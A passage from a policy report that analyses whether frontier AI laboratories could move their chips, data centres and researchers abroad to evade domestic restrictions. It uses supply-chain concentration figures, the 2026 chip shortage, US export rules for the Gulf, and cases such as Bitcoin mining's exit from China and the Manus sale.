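| Most advanced logic chips | Taiwan 90%, South Korea 10% | 8,200 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea 80%, United States 20% | 6,800 |
| Tobacco leaf | China just under 40%, India 13%, Brazil 12%, others | 1,800 |
| Crude oil | United States 16%, Russia 12%, Saudi Arabia 11%, others | 720 |

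The chip shares are rough. Sastry and colleagues put the 2020 split in contract manufacturing between TSMC and Samsung at 90–10, and Intel now makes some advanced chips too. But splitting the last 10% between Samsung and Intel would lower the index by at most 50 points. The memory shares change from quarter to quarter, but an index for two countries cannot fall below 5,000. Counting factories rather than headquarters would also change little, although TSMC has a plant in Arizona and Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

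The index also does not capture how the stages of the chip chain depend on one another. If Saudi Arabia stops selling oil, buyers lose about 11% of the supply, but if ASML, TSMC or the Korean memory makers stop selling to a country, that country cannot make or buy frontier chips, whatever the other suppliers do. A government that controls any one stage could in principle stop all frontier chip production.

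A country that loses access to finished chips notices within months, but losing access to EUV machines takes longer to have much effect. The country can keep using the machines it has, so the loss mainly affects the chips it would have made several years later. By the end of 2021, customers had 127 of the latest EUV machines in operation, and ASML has shipped many more since.

### Miller's comparison with OPEC

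The best-known comparison between chips and oil comes from Miller's book *Chip War* (2022). In a passage reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, he wrote that chips from Taiwan provided 37% of the world's new computing power each year, two Korean companies made 44% of the world's memory chips, and ASML built every EUV machine. He thought OPEC's 40% share of world oil production looked unimpressive by comparison.

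The contrast with oil is now sharper for AI chips. Miller's figure for Taiwan covered all devices, including phones and laptops, whereas TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. The two Korean companies supply around 80% of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML still has no competitor in EUV. Without the United Arab Emirates, OPEC would have produced only about 30% of the world's oil in 2025.

Miller's comparison overstates OPEC's concentration in one respect. Its 40% was the combined output of 13 governments that had to agree with one another, whereas TSMC has a single management. Saudi Arabia alone produced about 13% of the world's crude, as the Cato Institute notes. In his William Blair interview, Miller made a fairer comparison, between Saudi Arabia's 10 to 15% of oil and Taiwan's 90% of advanced chips.

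But he also compared all oil with a small part of the chip market, and almost any product looks concentrated if the category is narrow enough. "The most advanced chips" is the right category only for buyers who cannot use anything else. A developer can replace one new chip with several older ones, but this takes more electricity and wiring and slows training. These drawbacks soon become prohibitive at the frontier but may be acceptable for a smaller model, in which case the 90% figure exaggerates Taiwan's control of the supply.

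### Are the four properties of compute permanent?

Sastry and colleagues say that compute is a good target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute, data, algorithms and talent on each property, and only compute scores high on all four. Some of these properties come from the chip itself, and others from how developers use chips or from the state of the market.

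AI chips are easy to detect only in large clusters. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. But a server with eight of them fits in a van, and smugglers have moved many into China. Clusters are large because training works best when the chips are close together. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute would become much harder to detect if developers learned to train across many small sites. They add that some data centres could be underground, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing.

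Excludability is closer to being intrinsic to chips. Two people can use the same algorithm at once, but they can't both use the full power of the same chip, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it and shut everyone else out. Before a sale, Nvidia and the government that licenses its exports can use this power to limit relocation, but the power then passes to the buyer, who may be in another country. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could disable remotely, which would let the exporting state keep some of that power.

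Anyone with access to a data centre will still be able to count its chips, but the count may be a poor measure of what they can do. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold when measured by how well the chips run AI agents. Running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out. A treaty that capped 8-bit operations could therefore miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

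The argument that chip controls can keep frontier AI from relocating relies most on concentration, which depends entirely on the market. Sastry and colleagues accept that concentration could change, but for decades it has mostly increased. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory makers in the 1990s and three main ones today. New factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and companies that built them just before a slump often went bankrupt. Nikon still competes with ASML in immersion DUV machines (the most precise DUV type), but the AI Futures Project puts ASML's share at 98.7%, compared with about 91% in Lin's older data. High fixed costs and hard-won experience favour companies that are already ahead. A government willing to lose money for long enough can overcome both, but not quickly.

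### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, electricity was the most common limit on new AI data centres. In 2026 it was chips, according to CNAS. Within chip production, Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the main constraint. Advanced logic was less of a problem at first, because AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers and their designers could outbid phone makers for more. By 2026, they were also running out of wafers they could get this way.

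TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had come out in late 2022. They were cautious because during the pandemic customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and then cancelled. A new fab takes two to four years to build, so this caution in 2023 limited how many chips could be made in 2026.

In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make. Since then its 3-nanometre lines have run at or above their planned capacity, partly because the company has put off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre lines through 2028. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

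Much of this evidence comes from executives, who have a reason to tell investors that demand is enormous. Rental prices are harder to exaggerate. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though the price of computing power normally falls quickly.

The shortage has since spread to the machines. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. In October 2026 the company said its planned capacity would not fully meet demand in either year (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Hiring more people would not be enough, because ASML's output depends on how fast Zeiss and Trumpf can expand, as heise online's *Lithography systems* explains.

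Scarcity gives suppliers more leverage because they can refuse one customer and immediately sell to another. In March 2026, while Nvidia was waiting to learn whether it could sell its H200 to China, it moved some of the TSMC capacity reserved for that chip to its next generation, which American companies had already ordered. When chips are plentiful, an export ban means lost sales, and the companies lobby against it.

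A newcomer is in an even worse position than an established customer. Long-term contracts tie up so much logic and memory capacity that, according to CNAS, more is sometimes unavailable at any price. TSMC has turned down requests for extra capacity even from Nvidia and Broadcom. A relocated laboratory with plenty of money and a friendly host government would still have to wait behind existing customers.

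High prices also fund new supply, as they did for oil after 1973. Customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Most of the new money has so far gone to the companies that already dominate, which means supply can grow for some years without becoming much less concentrated. Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs is an exception, but he would also need machines from ASML.

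The larger problem is that chips are scarce because of demand from the same companies that a restriction would hold back. If the United States stopped its laboratories from training larger models, they would need fewer chips. Nvidia and TSMC would then have spare capacity and shareholders pressing them to use it, so refusing to sell abroad would again cost them money. Demand for running existing models might absorb the spare capacity. If it didn't, the suppliers would lose leverage just when governments most wanted to use it.

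### How a stock of chips ages

Oil keeps in the ground, and a field can produce for decades after it changes hands, whereas a cluster of chips stops being useful for training frontier models much sooner. For leading AI chips from Nvidia's V100 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A project that buys a chip two years after its release can therefore expect about two years of frontier use.

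The chips do not slow down in that time. Everyone else buys better ones, and more of them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August of that year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a project owns a cluster that equals the record on the day its supply stops. If the trend continues, its size relative to the record after t months is

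2^(−t/7)

The cluster would fall from joint first place to about 30% of the leader's size after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three, even though it kept all its chips.

The record can't keep doubling every seven months indefinitely, and the chip shortage may already be slowing its growth. Comparing the project with the largest site also exaggerates the gap, because companies can spread work over several sites. Even if the record doubled only every 14 months, the project would fall to about 17% of it after three years.

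Old chips remain useful. H100s still rent for high prices, mainly to run models rather than to train the largest ones. A project cut off from new chips could keep running its existing models, and better methods would let it get more from the same hardware.

The project falls behind only if others keep advancing. If the leading countries had restricted frontier training at home, the frontier would advance slowly or not at all, and a laboratory that had taken a large cluster abroad could stay near it for years. Its chips would fail one at a time, and without a supplier it would have to take parts from some servers to repair the rest.

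## Could the data centres be moved to another country?

A laboratory that moved its cluster abroad would most likely be moving it from the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to track where AI chips go, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The closeness of the 72% and 71% figures is a coincidence, because the five companies keep some of their chips abroad and smaller firms own some of the chips in the United States.

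About 18% of the compute is in neither the United States nor China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so that share is about 3 million, more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. But these chips are scattered over many countries, and American cloud companies own many of them.

### Why estimates for China differ

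Published estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold to mainland Chinese customers, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Computing power of chips that ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% |
| Chinese-owned chips, measured by the electricity they draw | about 11% |
| Computing power of known clusters, May 2025 | 15% |

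The lowest figure, 5%, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips. These may explain most of the gap between 5% and 10%, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is about 4% of the world total. The 11% comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same ownership database but measures gigawatts instead of computing capacity. If the 5% and 11% figures are both right, Chinese-owned chips do only about half as much computing per watt as the world average. That is plausible, because many of them are Huawei chips or Nvidia models with reduced performance.

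The 15% comes from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds because little information about Chinese systems is public. But the list also misses many American clusters, so China's true share could be higher or lower. None of the four estimates includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a US rule of November 2026 restricts.

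The American shares matter more for relocation than the Chinese one, because the US government can physically reach most of the world's AI chips and can give orders to the companies that own most of them.

### What a frontier site needs

Amazon began building a data centre for Anthropic on farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana, in 2024. By June 2025 it had a computing capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than those at any other site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee draws slightly less power than the Indiana site, about 946 megawatts, but has more computing capacity.

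New Carlisle had cost about $35 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions. Chips and servers usually make up well over half the cost of a data centre.

Few grids have a spare gigawatt, and new supply takes time. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, and the main makers of gas turbines are booked years ahead. A utility can build new power plants for a site, as Entergy Louisiana is doing for Meta with 2,260 megawatts of gas turbines. A developer can also use a cruder setup, as Musk's AI company did when it brought in turbines on trailers to get its first Memphis site running quickly.

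Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. The newest racks produce too much heat for fans to remove, so the operator has to pump liquid past the chips and then cool the liquid outside the building.

Building a data centre takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

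All of this is expensive and slow, but only the chips are a chokepoint. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, for instance, but a data centre can run on hydropower, coal, or solar panels and batteries instead. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Many of these may never open, since projects are easy to announce, but a relocating laboratory would need only one.

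China is the best evidence that constructing a data centre is not the hard part. It has plenty of electricity and builds quickly, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### What outsiders can see

A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI find candidate sites in company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then use permits and more detailed images to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Even free satellite images are clear enough to measure a campus's land area.

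Cooling equipment is especially informative about a data centre's capacity because it stands outdoors and has to be able to remove the heat from the chips. In early 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. A satellite image showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Researchers can find the largest sites without finding most of the chips. The 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide by then. Researchers also depend on permits, which American authorities publish but many other governments don't.

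Governments have better tools for finding data centres than researchers do. In April 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a large data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Its location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed the site, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Emirati officials are now considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. That would protect the chips and hide the buildings, but the power lines would still be visible and the facilities would still have to release heat outside.

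### Taking the chips along

The chips in a data centre can be moved to another country, though the building cannot. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, equates a gigawatt of capacity with roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72 that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so a gigawatt would fill some 7,000 racks weighing just under 10,000 tonnes in total. A large cargo plane could carry that weight in fewer than a hundred flights. This weight excludes cables, network switches and storage, and engineers would need months to reconnect and test everything. Still, freight would be a minor expense for an owner with $35 billion at stake.

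The chips would be useless until the new site had power and cooling. Unless the host country had spare capacity, it would have to build more, and the visible construction would give other governments a year or more of warning.

On paper, US Commerce Department regulations require a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. They also cover used chips and resale between foreign countries. As of July 2026, the department enforced this requirement only for countries on its national-security, missile-technology and arms-embargo lists, with some exceptions, and for companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). An American company could have shipped a cluster to Canada or Brazil without a licence.

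The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have limited chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it and at first promised a replacement, but in July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress there would be none, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports. The US government could close much of this gap by enforcing the worldwide requirement it already has, but it would have to do so before the chips were flown out.

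### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining, an industry built on specialised chips, left China quickly in 2021. Miners run machines that guess numbers to earn newly issued coins, and that spring China had almost half of the world's mining capacity, measured by computing power. In May the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and within weeks provinces were ordering miners to shut down. The whole network's computing power fell by about half between May and July, then returned to its old level around the end of the year.

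In data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of mining fell from 46% in April 2021 to zero in July. Over roughly the same months, the American share rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity and began cutting miners off. By early 2022 China's share was back up to about 21%, which suggests that many miners had never left and had only hidden their location. Cambridge infers locations from internet addresses that some mining groups provide, so miners can disguise theirs with software that routes traffic through another country.

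Leakage therefore reached close to 100% in about seven months. Bitcoin is an extreme case, because the network pays out the same number of coins however many machines are running. When half the miners stopped, the rest earned about twice as much per machine, which gave everyone a reason to plug in more.

Mining resembles AI in its appetite for electricity, and companies such as Core Scientific have since converted mining sites into AI data centres. But a mining machine works alone. It needs only a slow internet connection and a fan, and it can run in a shipping container beside a gas well. The chips in a frontier training cluster exchange data constantly, so they need fast links to one another, elaborate cooling and steady power. Miners could fill whatever small sites they found, whereas a frontier laboratory needs a few enormous ones. (Whether it could spread its training over many small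 sites is a separate matter.)

Bitcoin mining also had a chokepoint. The Chinese company Bitmain designed most of the machines, and TSMC and Samsung made nearly all of the advanced chips inside them. But nobody used it to stop the move. China wanted the miners gone and let them take their machines, and neither Taiwan nor South Korea had reason to refuse new orders. A concentrated supply chain keeps an industry in place only if the governments that control it want the industry to stay.

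### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres. By 2020 data centres were using about 7% of its electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022, for small amounts of capacity under strict efficiency rules. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had cheap land and power and a government eager for investment. Its data centre capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2024, or well over a gigawatt including planned sites.

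Hardly any data centres moved from Singapore to Johor. The existing ones kept running, and the growth that Singapore turned away took place in Johor instead. Many of the developers in Johor were large international companies that also operated in Singapore, so the owners in Johor weren't obviously more careless than those in Singapore. Johor has since turned down some applications too, partly because of the water data centres use.

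Johor is a closer match for AI than Bitcoin mining is, because its sites are large and some contain AI chips. Its growth also suggests that relocating by building new sites would take years rather than months. But most of Johor's early growth was in ordinary cloud computing for nearby customers, who benefit from a short connection. A training cluster can be almost anywhere, so a country that restricted training would have to worry about many possible destinations.

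Singapore wanted to save land and electricity, so it had no reason to object if Malaysia used its own. The United States did not block the chips either. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Malaysia became a major importer of AI hardware from Taiwan. Some of those chips probably went on to China.

### At sea and in orbit

A laboratory could in theory put its data centres at sea or in orbit instead of on a host country's land. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and later dropped the project. A Chinese company has sunk data centre modules off Hainan and is developing a site off Shanghai with a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, about 2% of New Carlisle's. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100, and Google has planned two test satellites for early 2027. SpaceX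 has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, but filing a request is only an early step towards a working cluster.

A data centre at sea or in orbit would still be subject to national law. A ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and under the Outer Space Treaty a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. A floating data centre could fly the flag of a country with loose rules, as shadow fleet tankers do, but it would need the same chips as one on land.

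### The Gulf

The Gulf states are more likely hosts because they have money and energy and badly want data centres. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. At full load it would use roughly a quarter as much electricity as the UAE does now. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it, and American companies will help to run it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, and 200 megawatts of it are due by the end of 2026.

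Press reports at the time described a preliminary deal to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) gives the figure only as "hundreds of thousands". At Soliman's ratio, 500,000 chips a year would fill the campus in about five years.

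The first large approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, buy up to 35,000 GB300s each (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Each company's full allotment would draw about 70 megawatts. On the same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Nearly a year later, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 chips.

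The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out, and in January 2026 Soliman was still urging it to publish them. More is public about the campus. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments also said they would strengthen checks on who uses the campus's computing power, and reserved that power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

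In July 2026 the United States went further and let some organisations in the UAE receive AI chips without a licence. The approved organisations are the UAE's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Others in the UAE still need a licence. Unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise, the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, and Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means.

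Four of the five largest frontier developers are on that list. Anthropic is not, but Amazon, which supplies much of its computing power, is. So most of these American laboratories already need no permission to send chips to the country best placed to host them if they relocated.

### Can a country that depends on American chips be a haven?

A compute haven is a country that would host large AI projects under weak rules, by analogy with a tax haven. The UAE would take a large risk by becoming one against American wishes, because its plans depend on years of further chip deliveries, and its government knows this. Hancock reports that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in a scandal in November 2026, Gulf governments worried that the US government would become more reluctant to approve exports. Members of Congress used his departure to push for stricter chip controls.

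The UAE also depends on the United States for protection, so it is unlikely to shelter a laboratory that the United States wants to shut down. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. The UAE now plans to spread most of the campus over several sites with air defences. Stargate UAE itself is near an air base that hosts American troops.

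But a threat to stop deliveries works only while the host still needs more chips. A government that meant to defy the United States would wait until its data centres were full, and the chips would then be useful for years, especially if a restriction had slowed the frontier elsewhere. The Gulf has too few chips now for this to be a serious worry, but that might change by 2030. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the completed campus, assuming chips of that date, would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, more than Stanford HAI counted in the whole world.

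A more likely problem is a haven that Washington permits. Tax havens are mostly small and survive because the larger countries they depend on tolerate them. The July rule cites the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, neither of which has anything to do with whether AI developers are careful. According to Freifeld, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's crypto company. Officials had argued over earlier licences for companies like G42, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule would leave no room for that debate.

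If the United States limited frontier training at home, a company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi would ask to continue training there under American security rules. It would have the support of a valued ally and would warn that Chinese laboratories would otherwise catch up. Officials could refuse, since the Commerce Department can amend its list and Congress can pass laws that bind American companies abroad. If they allowed it, frontier AI would relocate with American chips and the American government's approval.

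## Could the researchers and their knowledge be moved?

A laboratory that moved its chips to Abu Dhabi would also need people who could train a frontier model on them, and few people have trained one. If governments could stop those few from moving, or from working for anyone who had moved, their skill would be a chokepoint much like ASML's machines.

### How many people it takes

The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, according to the notes to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The estimate starts from the contributors that six developers listed for particular models. Google named 1,135 people for Gemini 1.5, Meta 559 for Llama 3 and OpenAI 470 for GPT-5, while the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 named fewer than 200 each. The six lists total 2,708, and the estimate is roughly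 double that to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little for their staff to be counted. Companies differ in whom they credit, so the figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Many people believe that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". This is one manager's impression, and the number is small partly because chips are scarce. People learn to manage an enormous training run by working on one, and only a handful of companies can afford to let them. The number would grow if more laboratories had large clusters.

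Expertise in oil and tobacco is far less scarce. The Society of Petroleum Engineers has more than 100,000 members, and drilling contractors rent out experienced crews to almost anyone who pays. Guyana had almost no oil industry before ExxonMobil and its contractors brought one. Tobacco leaf merchants send technicians to teach new growers, and after Zimbabwe seized its large farms, some of the farmers moved to Zambia and planted tobacco there.

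### Where they work and where they trained

About 80% of the people on the six lists worked for American companies, though some of Google's were in London. The American lead is smaller in counts of models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, but "notable" includes many models well behind the frontier.

Many AI researchers in America began their training elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo traced researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. These figures predate ChatGPT, and frontier laboratories now publish much less, so conference authors are a weaker guide than they used to be. But the first 11 hires Meta announced for its superintelligence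 laboratory in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven came from China.

China no longer depends on people who trained abroad. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's authors found that more than half had never left China to study or work. According to Bloomberg, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), much of the country's AI elite learned their skills after ChatGPT came out, mostly at Chinese technology giants and start-ups. An American ban on emigration would not affect researchers who trained in China.

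### Know-how that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing something and cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins asked scientists at British laboratories how they had copied a new type of laser. No laboratory had got one working from published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

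Chip factories depend heavily on this kind of knowledge. TSMC has every document about its own process, yet it sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan to train for its Arizona plant, some for more than a year. It still postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked workers who could install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan to help.

Large training runs also need experienced engineers. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. Engineers also have to judge whether a sudden jump in the model's error will pass or ruin the run, and which techniques that helped a small model will still help a much larger one. A wrong guess can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips.

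Some of what the laboratories know is secret rather than tacit. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A departing employee can pass on a secret in one conversation, but tacit skill takes longer to pass on because newcomers have to practise it.

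Neither researchers nor their knowledge has protected a lead in AI for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. DeepSeek already had a skilled team and thousands of chips, so a new laboratory would have needed more time. Even so, four months is very short compared with the two decades ASML spent on EUV. One likely reason for the difference is that AI engineers can put much of what they learn into software, which is easy to copy, while a chip engineer's skill is often tied to particular machines and chemicals.

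### How far a few hires go

Small groups have repeatedly carried methods from one laboratory to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released a chatbot, Claude, two years later. In 2023 Elon Musk and eleven researchers, mostly from other leading laboratories, started xAI (now SpaceXAI). By early 2025 its Grok 3 was among the world's best models.

Three French researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in the same year that xAI was founded. They released a good small model within months, but Mistral has never had one of the leading models. Its founders had much the same background as xAI's, but Mistral had far fewer chips than xAI, which filled a site in Memphis with more than 100,000 of Nvidia's best. Mistral also chose to build cheaper models, so chips may not explain the whole difference. The comparison still suggests that a dozen experienced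 people can start a frontier laboratory if somebody gives them the chips, but not otherwise.

Chinese companies also recruit from American laboratories. In 2025 ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, who had spent many years at Google, in charge of basic AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI.

The best-known case in chipmaking is Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC engineer who left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's highest court upheld an order that kept him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent. In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest foundry. China's EUV project has reportedly also recruited former ASML engineers.

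### What a government can forbid

A chokepoint works only if very few firms or states control it. Researchers are few, but each decides whom to work for. California, home to most of the American laboratories, does not let employers enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, though it allows exceptions for national security.

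Democracies use such exceptions. Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Under a 2022 law, Taiwan requires some people who work on sensitive technology with government funding to get approval before they travel to China. American export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. A government could apply similar rules to frontier AI as part of wider limits on research, but many of the workers it would be asking to stay are immigrants.

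Governments can also pay people to stay. The treaty notes cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research. They also cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to Soviet scientists with dangerous skills. Paying all 5,000 people at the top AI companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, a seventh of what Amazon's New Carlisle data centre had cost by May 2026. The most sought-after few would want far more. According to OpenAI's Sam Altman, Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025.

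Barnett points out that a small workforce is also easier to watch. If a government recruited top researchers for a secret project, their colleagues would probably notice they had gone. But tracking would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

Most people do not want to move, however. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. A restriction would give researchers a new reason to leave, especially if a foreign laboratory offered them work they could no longer do at home. Those who agreed with the restriction would tend to stay, so those who left would probably worry less about the dangers than their former colleagues. The relocated laboratory could therefore be more careless than the original, even if it hired only from the original's staff.

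### China's travel limits

China is more willing to stop people from leaving. It has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, and in 2026 it extended the restrictions to staff at private AI firms. According to Bloomberg's sources, leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since the start of the year. By late September, some executives in AI and chipmaking also needed permission for their spouses and children to go abroad, even briefly.

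The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that on 15 September China brought in broader rules, which allow exit bans on people officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. The rules also apply to Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, according to the news agency Kyodo in RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, though it is unclear how officials will enforce them.

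These rules may keep people who are already important enough to be on a list from leaving. Bloomberg suggests they may also push ambitious younger specialists to leave early in their careers, before anyone stops them.

### Manus leaves China

Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, had made officials in Beijing more worried about losing talent. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, launched it in March 2025 from offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, all within a few months. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), incorporating there let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. In December Meta bought Manus for more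 than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale. Meta complied, and in June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product; meanwhile, the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus announced in August that it would be independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this "a rare unwinding" of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

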